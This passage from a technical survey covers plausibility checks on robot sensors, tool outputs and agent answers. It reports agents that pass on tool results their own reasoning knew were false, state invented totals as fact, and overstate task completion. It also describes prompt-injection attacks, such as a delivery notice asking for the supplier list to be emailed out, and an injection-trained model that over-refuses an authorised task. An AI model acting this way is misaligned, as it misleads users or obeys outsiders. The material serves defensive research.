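To identify the false sources, suppose two states each explain the readings from p sources, with at most q sources false in each explanation. Together, the explanations reject at most 2q sources, so both states fit at least p − 2q of them. If those remaining sources determine the state, the two states must be the same, leaving only one explanation.

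*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relates this condition to error-correcting codes, which can likewise detect twice as many errors as they can correct. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) shows that, for linear systems, identifying the false sources and recovering the true state are equivalent problems. If the agent knows the true state, it can calculate what each source should have reported.

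An agent cannot identify the wrong inputs when half its sources can be false and agree with one another. Suppose four people count the same shelves separately, and two report 800 units and two report 900. The agent would receive these four numbers whether the shelves held 800 units or 900, so no calculation can tell which pair is false. Shoukry and Tabuada prove the corresponding result for linear systems, whose state cannot in general be recovered once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors. Accidental errors are less of a problem because two people who miscount independently will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, whereas an attacker can easily make two false counts match.

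The stock table has three figures for the goods received, so it can identify one false figure but not two that agree. If the receiving log and the invoices are both 100 units too low, B is zero and A and C raise alarms. The table then points to the stock reading or the shipping log, although both are correct. (If the attacker also changes the implied figure to match, no residual remains at all.)

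These counts assume that correct sources agree exactly. With noise, a slightly false report can pass, but Lee and colleagues prove a limit on the error it can cause. Suppose three people count the shelves, each correct count is within 5 units of the truth, and at most one count is false. Their test raises an alarm if any count differs from the average of the three by more than about 8.7 units. Otherwise, the average is within about 13.7 units of the truth.

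### Sources with a shared origin

The rule counts independent sources, and two reports with the same origin are not independent. Suppose the supplier's computer produces both the invoices and the delivery notices, and the warehouse fills in its receiving log automatically from those notices. If the computer leaves out a delivery of 100 units, the invoice and receiving totals are both 100 too low. The signature table then points to the stock reading, and the agent may reject a correct count. This is worse than having no isolation, because the agent would then have known that it couldn't tell which input was wrong.

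The designer should therefore trace each source to its origin, count the origins, and add a row to the signature table for each shared origin. A row for the supplier's computer would show alarms on A and C, the same pattern as a false stock reading, so the designer would know that the table can't distinguish the two.

GPS has the same weakness. The FAA manual warns about faulty equipment that rebroadcasts GPS signals for aircraft maintenance. A nearby aircraft may then receive the signals of many satellites through a single transmitter. The measured distances to the satellites can agree with one another and still give the wrong position. RAIM is only partly effective against this, and air traffic controllers may be the only people able to notice the error.

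For this reason, an airliner that navigates mainly by GPS needs a non-GPS backup over land and within 50 nautical miles of shore. Farther out, the FAA accepts two GPS-based systems as independent because the risk of disrupted or manipulated signals is low there. Whether two sources count as independent therefore depends on the threat. A second GPS receiver helps if the first breaks, but not if both receive the same false signal.

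### Giving the residuals to a language model

A check with several residuals can pass them to the agent separately or combine them into one score. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using language models that ran optical experiments, such as shaping a laser beam or reconstructing an object's surface from projected patterns. At each step, the model chose an action and received a performance score. In some versions of the test, it also received residuals, each measuring how far the experiment was from meeting a particular physical condition. The researchers judged the real result against a reference that the model never saw.

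They counted how often the score rose although the real result did not improve. In beam shaping, for instance, the score could rise while light spread outside the intended area. The rate depended on what the model received:

| Feedback | Score increases without real improvement |
|---|---|
| Performance score only | 39.5% of decisions |
| Performance score and one combined residual score | 11.6% |
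| Performance score and separate residuals | 2.3% |

The combined score gave equal weight to every violation. It showed the model that something was wrong, but not what to correct.

Another comparison tested whether the model needs to be told what each residual means. In the anonymous version, the model received the correct values in shuffled order, without names. The labelled version restored the names and added units, directions and limits. Labels reduced the use of resources such as camera images by 8.6% of the full budget, and descriptions of the physical conditions reduced it by another 5.3%. These figures measure efficiency, so they don't show whether labels also reduce the number of misleading score increases.

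The experiments support giving an agent separate, labelled residuals, but they are only indirect evidence about false inputs. The main comparisons were run in simulation and tested whether the model could improve an experiment, not whether it could find a corrupted sensor. Even with residuals, the model often chose poorly. In the surface reconstruction task, Xu and colleagues compared the model's choice with five alternatives. The model had picked the best of the six 34% of the time with residuals and 2% of the time with the score alone. Random choice would give about 17%.

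A language model may also be unnecessary for routine cases. Xu and colleagues compared one with a fixed rule that had the same residuals and actions available. The rule used slightly less of the budget under familiar conditions (by 0.8% of the total), but the language model used less under changed conditions (by 2.5%). In the warehouse, ordinary software could look up each alarm pattern in the signature table and send the language model only unlisted patterns, along with the name, size and normal range of each residual.

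## Checks on cameras and other robot sensors

Without a plausibility check, a robot's controller may act on any sensor reading it receives. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that chose a simulated robot's movements from a description of the distances to nearby obstacles. The description was false in 90 runs, and the model acted on it in all 90, turning or stopping for obstacles that did not exist. In 30 of those runs, the false readings showed a clear path ahead, but the model stopped anyway. The experiment covered one model and ran entirely in software, without live sensor data.

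Stopping is sensible when a robot is surrounded, so the lack of a check is more at fault than the model's reasoning. Dorzhiev attributes the outcome to a controller that never compares the readings with another sensor's or with earlier ones. A monitor on the robot's commands would not have helped, because the commands were appropriate for the reported obstacles.

Robots that plan with a world model are also vulnerable to false sensor readings. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) points out that such readings give the world model a false starting state, and its predictions from there can still be consistent with one another. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) catalogued 58 attacks and 61 defences. They found that defences concentrate on the robot's actions, and that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to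 protecting its picture of the world.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) presents a check for robots that run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The check is meant to guard against adversarial patches, which are patterns placed in the camera's view to make the network misread the scene. A patch designed with a public model can also work on private versions of that model and on tasks the attacker has never seen.

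The patches they studied had a common side effect, which was to disturb the network's perception of the robot itself. Some made the network respond as if there were a second robot arm in the picture, and others hid the real one. But a patch can't move the real arm, and sensors in the joints measure its position without using the camera. (Engineers call this proprioception.) The check compares the two:

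1. From the joint readings and the manufacturer's 3D model of the arm, the program calculates the positions of points on the wrist, palm and gripper. The camera's known position then determines where those points should appear in the image.
2. The vision network divides the image into small squares and describes each with a list of numbers. The program measures how closely each list resembles those of robot squares and background squares in normal images.
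3. It converts these measurements into weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the squares that most resemble the robot.
4. It calculates how far the weighted squares lie from the predicted position of the robot.

With π<sub>k</sub> for the weight of square k, and d<sub>k</sub> for its distance from the nearest square where the robot should appear, the residual is

D = √(Σ π<sub>k</sub> d<sub>k</sub>²)

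If all the weight falls where the robot should be, D is zero. If a tenth of it falls on a patch ten squares away instead, D = √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 squares.

The method needs no examples of attacks. To set the threshold, Wang, Xu and Li added patches of random noise to normal images and chose a value that flagged fewer than 5% of them. They tested the check in simulation on two openly available models, OpenVLA and π₀, with four groups of tasks. It detected 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π₀, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9%.

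They also measured the probability that an attacked image scores higher than a normal one, as in the ACTUS tests. The joint comparison's result, averaged over the task groups, was between 0.950 and 0.999 for every attack. The best of five methods that examine only the image came close on most patches and did slightly better on those designed for π₀. All five did much worse when the attack was a picture of a second robot arm. The best scored 0.78 on OpenVLA and 0.71 on π₀, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for the joint comparison. A robot arm looks ordinary in a picture of a robot's workspace, so the joint readings are needed to tell that this one is in the wrong place.

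After an alarm, the program finds the squares outside the predicted robot area that contribute most to D. It makes the network ignore them, a few at a time, until D falls below the threshold or the program reaches a set limit. The average share of tasks completed was:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68% | 1% | 62% |
| π₀ | 92% | 56% | 89% |

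The last two columns show averages over eight attacks on OpenVLA and four on π₀. π₀ did better without a defence partly because two of the four attacks on it transferred poorly to new tasks.

When there was no attack, the defence left the averages at 68% and 92%. Even at 1.7% per image, false alarms are likely over a long task, but here each one only makes the network ignore part of one image, which is much less disruptive than stopping the robot.

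Wang, Xu and Li also tested a real arm by instructing it to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the check detected the attack in all 20 trials and the arm completed the task in 16. These trials used one kind of patch and one task, and with 20 trials, a check that catches 86% of attacks would detect every one about 5% of the time. Wang, Xu and Li don't report how often the check raised false alarms on the real arm.

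The check also responds when someone accidentally knocks the camera, because the robot no longer appears where the program predicts. The detection score was about 0.85 to 0.88 for a rotation of 3 degrees and 0.95 for 5 degrees. However, the alarm doesn't show whether a patch or a moved camera caused it, and ignoring parts of the image would not correct for a moved camera. Ordinary changes in lighting and background affected the check less, and the detection score for attacks stayed above 0.90 in every test that included these changes.

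An adaptive attacker knows the check and designs the manipulation to evade it. Wang, Xu and Li simulated one who knew the whole method and designed patches to mislead the robot while keeping D small. Effective patches were easy to detect, and as patches became harder to detect, their effect fell towards that of random noise. The same happened when the attacker tried to leave the network's perception of the robot intact. This is good evidence for the method, but both experiments used variants of a single attack on OpenVLA and one group of tasks. A different attack might keep more of its effect while avoiding detection.

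Wang, Xu and Li acknowledge that an attacker may be able to change how the network perceives another object without affecting how it perceives the robot. If the network identifies a different toy as the duck, the arm still appears in the right place, so D stays small and the check misses the attack. They argue that such attacks may require detailed knowledge of the task and so transfer less easily. That would make them harder to carry out, but it wouldn't stop an attacker targeting a particular robot.

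### Choosing sensors by surprise

*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* describes a method that does not rely on any particular sensor. The agent has several sensors and a learned world model, DreamerV3. At each step it keeps the group of sensors whose readings surprise the model least, as measured by the KL divergence described earlier, and ignores the rest. Seven sensors form 127 possible groups, so trying them all is slow. A faster version that ranks the sensors performed about as well. The researchers also switched sensors off at random during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would surprise the model.

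Tests of the sensor-selection method in CARLA, a driving simulator, covered three tasks: obeying a stop sign, turning right and driving on a four-lane road. Random pixel noise, glare, unstable brightness or delayed images corrupted up to five sensors. As more sensors failed, the unmodified agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the score of the agent that selected its sensors fell much less. Delayed images made every method perform worse. An agent that had the advantage of training on images with random noise handled that noise about as well as the sensor-selecting agent. In Safety Gymnasium, where simulated robots pursue goals while avoiding hazards, sensor selection also gave the best results under most failures.

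In all these tests, at least one sensor stayed clean. Four of the seven inputs in CARLA were just versions of the same bird's-eye view. In a real car, those four would probably depend on the same cameras and map, so a single fault could corrupt them all.

An agent with only one camera can't choose among sensors, so it tests whether its model can reconstruct the image. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal, the agent uses the model's prediction instead of the image. In the CARLA driving simulator, this method gave the best scores on the four-lane road. Performance depended more on how many images were corrupted than on how badly. But the test doesn't use earlier images, so a clear picture of the wrong road would probably pass.

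The researchers also tested image rejection with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video-generating world model. They corrupted 75% of the frames in a video of a robot pouring and scored the quality of the video Cosmos generated from it. Rejecting bad frames raised the average score from 0.755 to 0.810. This suggests that filtering can help a very different kind of world model, but the experiment measured only video quality. No robot acted on the result, and the method did not have to choose among sensors.

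All of these corruptions were noise, which usually moves a reading away from the model's prediction. An attacker can instead create a false reading that matches the prediction. For example, when a pedestrian steps into the road, the attacker could make one camera show the road still empty, as the model predicted. The agent may then reject the sensor that correctly detected the pedestrian.

Attackers can also target the world model itself. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) made invisible changes to images that caused visual world models to predict incoherent futures.

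### Monitors trained on normal runs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, used prediction errors to detect changes in an agent's environment well before current world models existed. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* describes an early system by da Silva and colleagues that kept a separate predictor for each environment it had met. When none of the predictors was accurate, the system trained a new one.

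*Self-adapting Robotic Agents* applies the idea to DreamerV3, with an alarm when the average residual is more than three standard deviations from its running mean. In one experiment, the researchers put socks on the rear wheels of a model car. The car slipped in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average residual hardly changed. The error in the predicted turning rate had a clear peak, but it disappeared when averaged with the errors in the other measurements.

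Two studies from 2026 give false-alarm rates for monitors that learn from successful robot runs. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues monitored a surgical robot that handled needles, rings, artificial tissue and a small tube. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues monitored a two-armed robot that a technician steered remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. Both studies looked for failures from any cause, such as a dropped needle or cable, so the detection rates below are shares of failed runs, not of corrupted inputs.

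| Robot | Score | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical (wrist camera) | Likelihood of the observed image | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Surgical (wrist camera) | Prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Surgical (wrist camera) | Model's uncertainty | 4.1% | 0% |
| Two-armed | Prediction error | 87.5% | 11.7% |
| Two-armed | Model's uncertainty | 95.1% | 12.1% |

The three surgical scores come from the same world model, which learns to use recent images and the robot's commands to turn random noise into a description of the image that should come next. To score a real image, the program runs this process backwards. A normal image leads back to typical noise, while an abnormal one leads to a point far from it. Plain prediction error compares the image with a single predicted outcome, and Huang and colleagues suggest it did poorly because it treats harmless variation as error.

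The model's uncertainty was the better score on the two-armed robot but almost useless on the surgical one, although Huang and colleagues estimated it differently. A score that works on one robot therefore needs to be tested again on the next. Noisy measurements can also change how the scores rank. On the crane that Beddow and colleagues monitored, methods based only on prediction error lost 44% of their average precision when cameras replaced precise measurements. Average precision rewards detections and penalises false alarms.

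The false-alarm rates in the table are per run. Both teams calibrated their thresholds on the highest score in each successful run, which accounts for the many readings in a run. But each run then supplies only one calibration value, so the lowest false-alarm rate that conformal calibration could guarantee was 5% for the surgical robot, which had 19 runs, and 12.5% for the two-armed robot, which had 7.

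The test sets were small as well. The surgical monitor's 2.5% false-alarm rate comes from 2 alarms in 80 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.7% to 8.7%. Ward and colleagues tested on only 7 normal and 9 failed runs, and their false-alarm rate varied widely depending on which runs they used for calibration.

In 50 of the surgical robot's 320 failed runs, the camera images were false. Huang and colleagues covered the view with simulated blood in 40 runs and froze the picture in the other 10. The likelihood score detected 49 of the 50 from the wrist camera, while plain prediction error detected 4.

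A frozen image looks normal on its own, and a method that judged each image separately detected only one frozen camera in ten. The likelihood score detected nine in ten, but only two in ten when Huang and colleagues withheld the robot's commands from the model. A still picture is suspicious only if the robot should be moving. Detection took 1.7 seconds on average, during which a robot that acts ten times a second takes 17 more actions. Huang and colleagues note that a dedicated check may be enough for this fault. It could, for example, compare successive images while the robot is moving.

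A monitor can score well just because failed runs last longer than successful ones, which gives it more chances to raise an alarm. *EgoOddball* (2026) describes a study in which a simple counter perfectly separated failed runs from successful ones. In the same study, another monitor's detection score fell from 0.979 to 0.637 when the researchers controlled for run length by testing it on early parts of the runs.

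### Trusted references and what an attack must disturb

Of these checks, only the joint comparison faced deliberate attacks. It relies on a trusted reference, a source of information that the designer assumes the attacker can't alter. Wang, Xu and Li assume that the joint readings are correct, so they can identify the false source without a third one to compare. If a joint sensor failed, the program would calculate the wrong position for the arm, treat the camera image as false, and might make the network ignore the real arm. Schiaparelli's designers made a similar mistake when they assumed that any mismatch meant the radar was faulty.

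Which source to trust depends on the attacker. In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who breaks into a factory's control network and replaces the joint readings with old, normal ones. A check that uses only those readings may find nothing wrong. They installed an overhead camera independent of the robot controller, estimated the joint angles from its images, and compared these with the reported angles. On a real robot, this detected replayed readings earlier than three other methods, even when the robot's hand was less than a centimetre from where it should have been. A factory guarding against both patches and network intruders can't fully trust either source, so it would need a third.

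A trusted reference helps only if the attack changes something the check compares against it. The patches in the joint comparison disturbed the network's perception of the robot, and they lost most of their effect when the attacker tried to avoid this. An attack that makes the network mistake another toy for the duck can leave that perception unchanged, in which case accurate joint readings don't help. To catch it, the designer would need another check, such as whether the object weighs what the duck should when the arm lifts it.

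Sensor selection by surprise lacks both protections. It compares readings with the model's own expectation, which depends on earlier readings from the same sensors, and a false reading doesn't have to be surprising. The surgical monitor is better protected because it also uses the robot's commands, which don't come directly from the camera. To pass, a false video would have to show the movements those commands should produce. A frozen picture fails, but an attacker who knew the commands might be able to produce a video that passes. Huang and colleagues did not test for this.

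## Checks on the outputs of software tools

A language model can read what its tools return, so it might notice a false result without a separate check. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by falsifying tool results and recording what agents did next. The agents noticed most failures that came with an error message, but they often accepted wrong values in the right format, sometimes after working out the correct value themselves.

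### What agents notice unaided

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six language models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated software, such as a file system, a trading service and a travel-booking service. In four-fifths of the 1,920 trials, a layer between the agent and its tools caused a single failure. Three kinds of failure, a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, came with an error message. The fourth was a silent error, in which the tool worked normally but the layer altered its result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A separate language model then read the result and the agent's next message, without knowing whether anything was wrong, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

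| Tool result | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Silent error | 58.8% |
| Nothing wrong | 26.8% |

Agents detected the three visible failures at almost the same rate, although these failures require different responses, so the agents seem to react mainly to the error message.

If we treat the agent's suspicion as a check, it has a detection rate of 58.8% and a false-alarm rate of 26.8%. Suppose 1% of tool outputs contain silent errors and the rest are correct. Out of 10,000 outputs, the agent would flag about 59 of the 100 corrupted ones and 2,653 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about 2% of the 2,712 flagged outputs would be corrupted.

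A flag from the agent therefore multiplies the odds of corruption by only 0.588 / 0.268 = 2.2, compared with 352 for an alarm in the earlier stock example. The lack of a flag is not very informative either, because about 0.6% of the outputs the agent accepts would still be corrupted.

These rates are approximate. The judging model agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both labelled, so some of the 26.8% false-alarm rate may come from labelling mistakes. But even if the true rate were half that, only about 4% of flagged outputs would be corrupted.

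Asking agents to check tool results made no clear difference to how often they caught silent errors. When Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, their detection rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. He also compared three models with versions that reason at length before answering, and the reasoning versions flagged failures 9.3 percentage points less often. However, he counted only what the agents wrote, so problems they noticed but did not mention counted as missed.

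### Passing on a result the model knows is false

Agents sometimes notice a problem without mentioning it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code. They replaced the relevant part of each result with something false but plausible, such as the name of a former German chancellor instead of the current one. They also identified which questions each model could answer correctly without the tool.

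| Tool | False result adopted, all questions | False result adopted, questions the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a tool's result is not necessarily a mistake, since people give agents tools to find out what the model doesn't know. The last column is stronger evidence of misplaced trust. For example, without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading false search results. Agents also adopted 12.6% of search results containing an unrelated value, such as 11 as the name of the German chancellor.

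Full reasoning was available for two Qwen models, and it mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false result from the code tool. In 73% and 64% of those runs, the reasoning included the correct value, but the model still gave the user the false one. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the answers that contained a false result warned the user. A check that only informs the agent may therefore fail even if the agent interprets the warning correctly, which is a good reason for ordinary software to hold the result instead.

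Agents seem to accept false results partly because a tool returned them. In a test with six of the models, agents adopted 40.2% of false calculations when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the same output appeared in the user's message. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the source may not explain the whole gap.

Larger models were generally better at resisting false results, though not with every tool. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, still adopted about half of the plausible false results. Newer models may do better, but greater ability doesn't guarantee it. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), stronger models deferred more completely to a neural-network tool, even though they had better alternatives of their own.

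Yang and colleagues had slightly more success with prompts than Kraishan did. Telling the models to verify conflicting results through further tool calls reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tool outputs were uncorrupted. The gain may have been small because they fixed the false answer to each search question in advance, so another search would tend to return it again. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered adoption in search to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with uncorrupted search results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

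Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) had seen this tendency in much weaker models. In *Tools Fail*, they gave five models simple arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with the output of a broken calculator. The calculator replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or reversed the sign. The models often copied the false result and invented a justification for it, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator. Warning GPT-3.5 that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy from 46% to 81% when it also reasoned step by step. Kraishan suggests that such a warning worked better in that study because the models were judging a single result, whereas his agents had to notice the error while carrying out a plan.

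Sun and colleagues also asked the models to accept or reject each result. GPT-4 was right 92% of the time without any warning that results might be false, but half of the results in that test were false. If only 1% were false and GPT-4 were equally accurate on true and false results, it would raise about nine false alarms for every false result it caught. The models' rejections also depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the numerical error. A residual computed by subtraction does not depend on the number of characters changed.

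### What a second attempt adds

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for measuring whether checking helps. Its tasks ask an agent to analyse small tables, for example to find the store with the highest revenue. The agent does each task once with the tools' real results and once with results that a program has altered. The question, tables and model stay the same, so the comparison shows how much harm the false results do. The program never changes the tables, so the agent can still find the right answer by going back to them.

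Some of the alterations change a number, for instance by scaling a total or using the wrong denominator. Others change what the number refers to, by swapping two stores or exchanging the treatment and control groups of an experiment. In the main test, the program altered only the first suitable result. Tao and Yin ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three frameworks, which are software packages that connect a model to its tools:

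| Framework | Success with honest tools | Success with a false result | False answer adopted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 27% |

The last column covers only runs in which the agent received a false result. In 14% to 26% of runs it received none, because it never made a call that the program could alter. Success in the runs with false results therefore probably fell more steeply than the table shows.

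Tao and Yin then compared four ways of doing a task, using Claude Haiku 4.5 in LangGraph. The first was a single attempt. The second was to do the whole task twice, without showing the model the first answer on the second attempt, and keep the second answer. The third was to show the model the first answer on the second attempt and ask it to verify that answer against the data. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the model also had a checklist on both attempts, covering items such as units, denominators and column meanings.

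| Method | Success with a false result | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Verification of the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with a checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

The plain second attempt did best, although nobody told the agent to check anything. The program had probably already made its one alteration, so the second attempt could get unaltered data. Verification could also get unaltered data, but seeing the first answer may have biased the agent.

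The ranking of the three two-attempt methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because the automatic scorer missed some correct answers. Two people rescored a separate set of 20 tasks and found success rates of 80% for the single attempt, 100% for both the plain second attempt and verification, and 95% for verification with a checklist. All three two-attempt methods again did better than the single attempt, but the plain second attempt did no better than verification.

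Tao and Yin tested more directly how much uncorrupted data matters, using 24 questions about three public data sets. They corrupted every mention of the answer in the data given to the first attempt, and all 24 first answers were wrong. With uncorrupted data, a fresh second attempt was right in all 48 runs, and a review of the first attempt was right in 47 of 48. When the second attempt also received corrupted data, neither method was ever right.

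*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports a similar pattern in agents that answer questions by searching for several facts. One important result in a successful run was replaced, and the agent then continued with tools that returned genuine results. Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of runs, but in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, which left the tool failure unreported.

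A second attempt is much less useful if the fault persists. Tao and Yin repeated their experiment with the three two-attempt methods, altering each suitable result with a probability between 25% and 100%. A false result reached the agent in 1,054 runs. In 101 of these, the agent gathered fresh evidence after seeing the false result and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned false data. Each of the other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the automatic analysis found the correct answer in only one of them. Most of these agents therefore gave the false answer without having received good evidence from their checks.

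When the program altered every suitable result, the scorer found no agent that adopted a false answer without checking first. These agents would have seemed careful to anyone who judged them by how often they checked. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) likewise identifies the main danger as misleading results that keep an agent from recovering, which can leave it worse off than if it had received no evidence.

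Repeating a call makes sense after a temporary fault, such as a result garbled in transit, but not when someone has altered the database. None of the checks in ToxicBench used a source independent of the original tables, so the experiments don't show how agents would handle a false table.

### A correct number attached to the wrong store

In one ToxicBench task, Store B has the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered result attributes that amount to Store A. A range check tests whether the revenue is positive and no larger than a store could plausibly earn, not whether it belongs to the store named. The altered result passes because $450,000 is a real store's revenue.

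In ToxicBench, these errors did about as much harm as wrong numbers. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents succeeded on average in 59% of tasks with swapped labels and 50% of tasks with wrongly scaled totals.

Checking the total can also miss an error. Suppose the warehouse should hold 800 units of one product and 300 of another, and the tool swaps the two counts. Both counts are within the shelf capacity of 1,200, and the total is still 1,100. The stock equation catches the swap because it predicts each product's count separately, giving residuals of 300 − 800 = −500 and 800 − 300 = 500. A tool contract can apply this test before the counts reach the agent.

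To check the revenue figure, the program needs a similar relation for each store, such as the sum of that store's sales. The relation must also be precise enough for the question. If Store A earned $449,000 and Store B earned $450,000, swapping the figures changes each by only about 0.2%. That is far too small for most approximate predictions to detect, but it reverses the ranking. In this case the program should recompute the totals from the individual sales, because a forecast based on last month's revenue would be too rough.

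### Comparing the answer with the tool records

A check can also run at the end of a task and compare the agent's answer with what its tools returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built such a monitor after testing four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In 17.3% of 2,100 runs with planned faults, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 38.3% when the fault was that a tool returned only part of the data. In one such run, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750.

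When Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned, incomplete data led to false answers in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% for a message that the data was unavailable. An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help when data was missing without an error message, since the agent may not have detected the gap.

Reasoning did help in this experiment, as the share of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% without it. Yang and colleagues similarly found that two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible false results when they reasoned first. These findings, along with the conflicts that the Qwen models detected but did not report, suggest that Kraishan's measure may understate what reasoning models detect.

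The monitor tests the final answer in up to four stages:

1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value that the program can test, the agent has to state its result again.
3. **Recomputing.** For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation from the rows that the tools returned. It does this before the grounding test can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
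4. **Drift.** A language model judges whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

An agent whose answer is rejected can revise it once. Kaynar and colleagues adopted this design after an early version used a language model to judge whether the answer was invented. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

| Outcome | No monitor | Without the drift stage | All four stages |
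|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| False answer stated as fact | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| False answer when data was incomplete | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

Some of this improvement may come from the monitor's suggestions during the task rather than from its check of the answer. Once an error has appeared, the monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to suggest corrections. It can't do this when a tool returns incomplete data without an error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault.

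The stages also check the answer against the tool results and assume that those results are correct, whereas a plausibility check must test the results themselves. The $32,000 total passes because it is the correct sum of the rows that the agent received. To catch the error, the program would need information about the missing rows, such as the number of rows the file should contain or the total from an independent ledger. The monitor can catch an agent that misreports its inputs, but it would need a world model to detect that the inputs are wrong.

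Replacing the program with a language model that reads the whole record is unlikely to solve this. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five models as judges of whether agents had falsely claimed to finish a task. On one benchmark, the best judge scored a false claim above a true one at most 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The judges relied on cues such as confident closing remarks instead of verified changes to the software. A simple detector based on word frequencies did so 83% of the time on the same benchmark, though it has to learn the patterns of each kind of task.

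### False facts and injected instructions

A false tool result misleads an agent about the world but doesn't change its goal. The purchasing agent that accepts a count of 900 is still trying to restock the shelves. Prompt injection is an attempt to change what the agent does. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) defines an injection as a request in the text of a tool output for the agent to do something other than what its user asked.

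Such text can appear in a message whose facts are all true. Suppose a delivery notice correctly lists 120 units and ends with an instruction to email the company's supplier list to an outside address. The notice matches the receiving log and the stock equation balances, so every residual is zero. A language model is vulnerable to the added sentence because it processes trusted instructions and outside data as a single sequence of text, without a firm barrier between them (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, 2026).

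Rejecting every output that contains an instruction would stop many legitimate tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, and argues that most instructions in outside data are harmless or useful. A detector can also mistake a harmless confirmation message for an attack, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) illustrates.

Training a model to resist injections can cause the same problem. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) describes an agent that a user had authorised to change a password without further help. The original model looked up the verification code with its tools and finished the task. After training against injections, the model stopped and asked the user for the code. The paper introduces a training method that includes legitimate instructions from tools. With one Gemma model, this method reduced the attack success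 rate on a standard benchmark from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered normal task success by only one percentage point. The attacks did not adapt to the trained model, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

### Which injections a world model could flag

A world model can help when the injected text makes a claim that the agent can compare with something else:

| Injected text | What the check could compare |
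|---|---|
| A claim that stock is zero, with a request to order 1,000 units | The claim and the stock equation |
| A supplier's "new" bank account | The account and one that the supplier confirmed by phone |
| An extra command in a tool's description | The description and the tool's code |
| A request to email the supplier list | No factual claim to compare |
| A request to order from a different approved supplier | No factual claim to compare |

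*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) tested the comparison in the third row. An agent reads a description of each tool before deciding which to use, so an attacker who controls the description can hide commands in it. The method treats the tool's code as the trusted reference. A language model summarises what the code does, then looks for anything in the description that the summary doesn't support.

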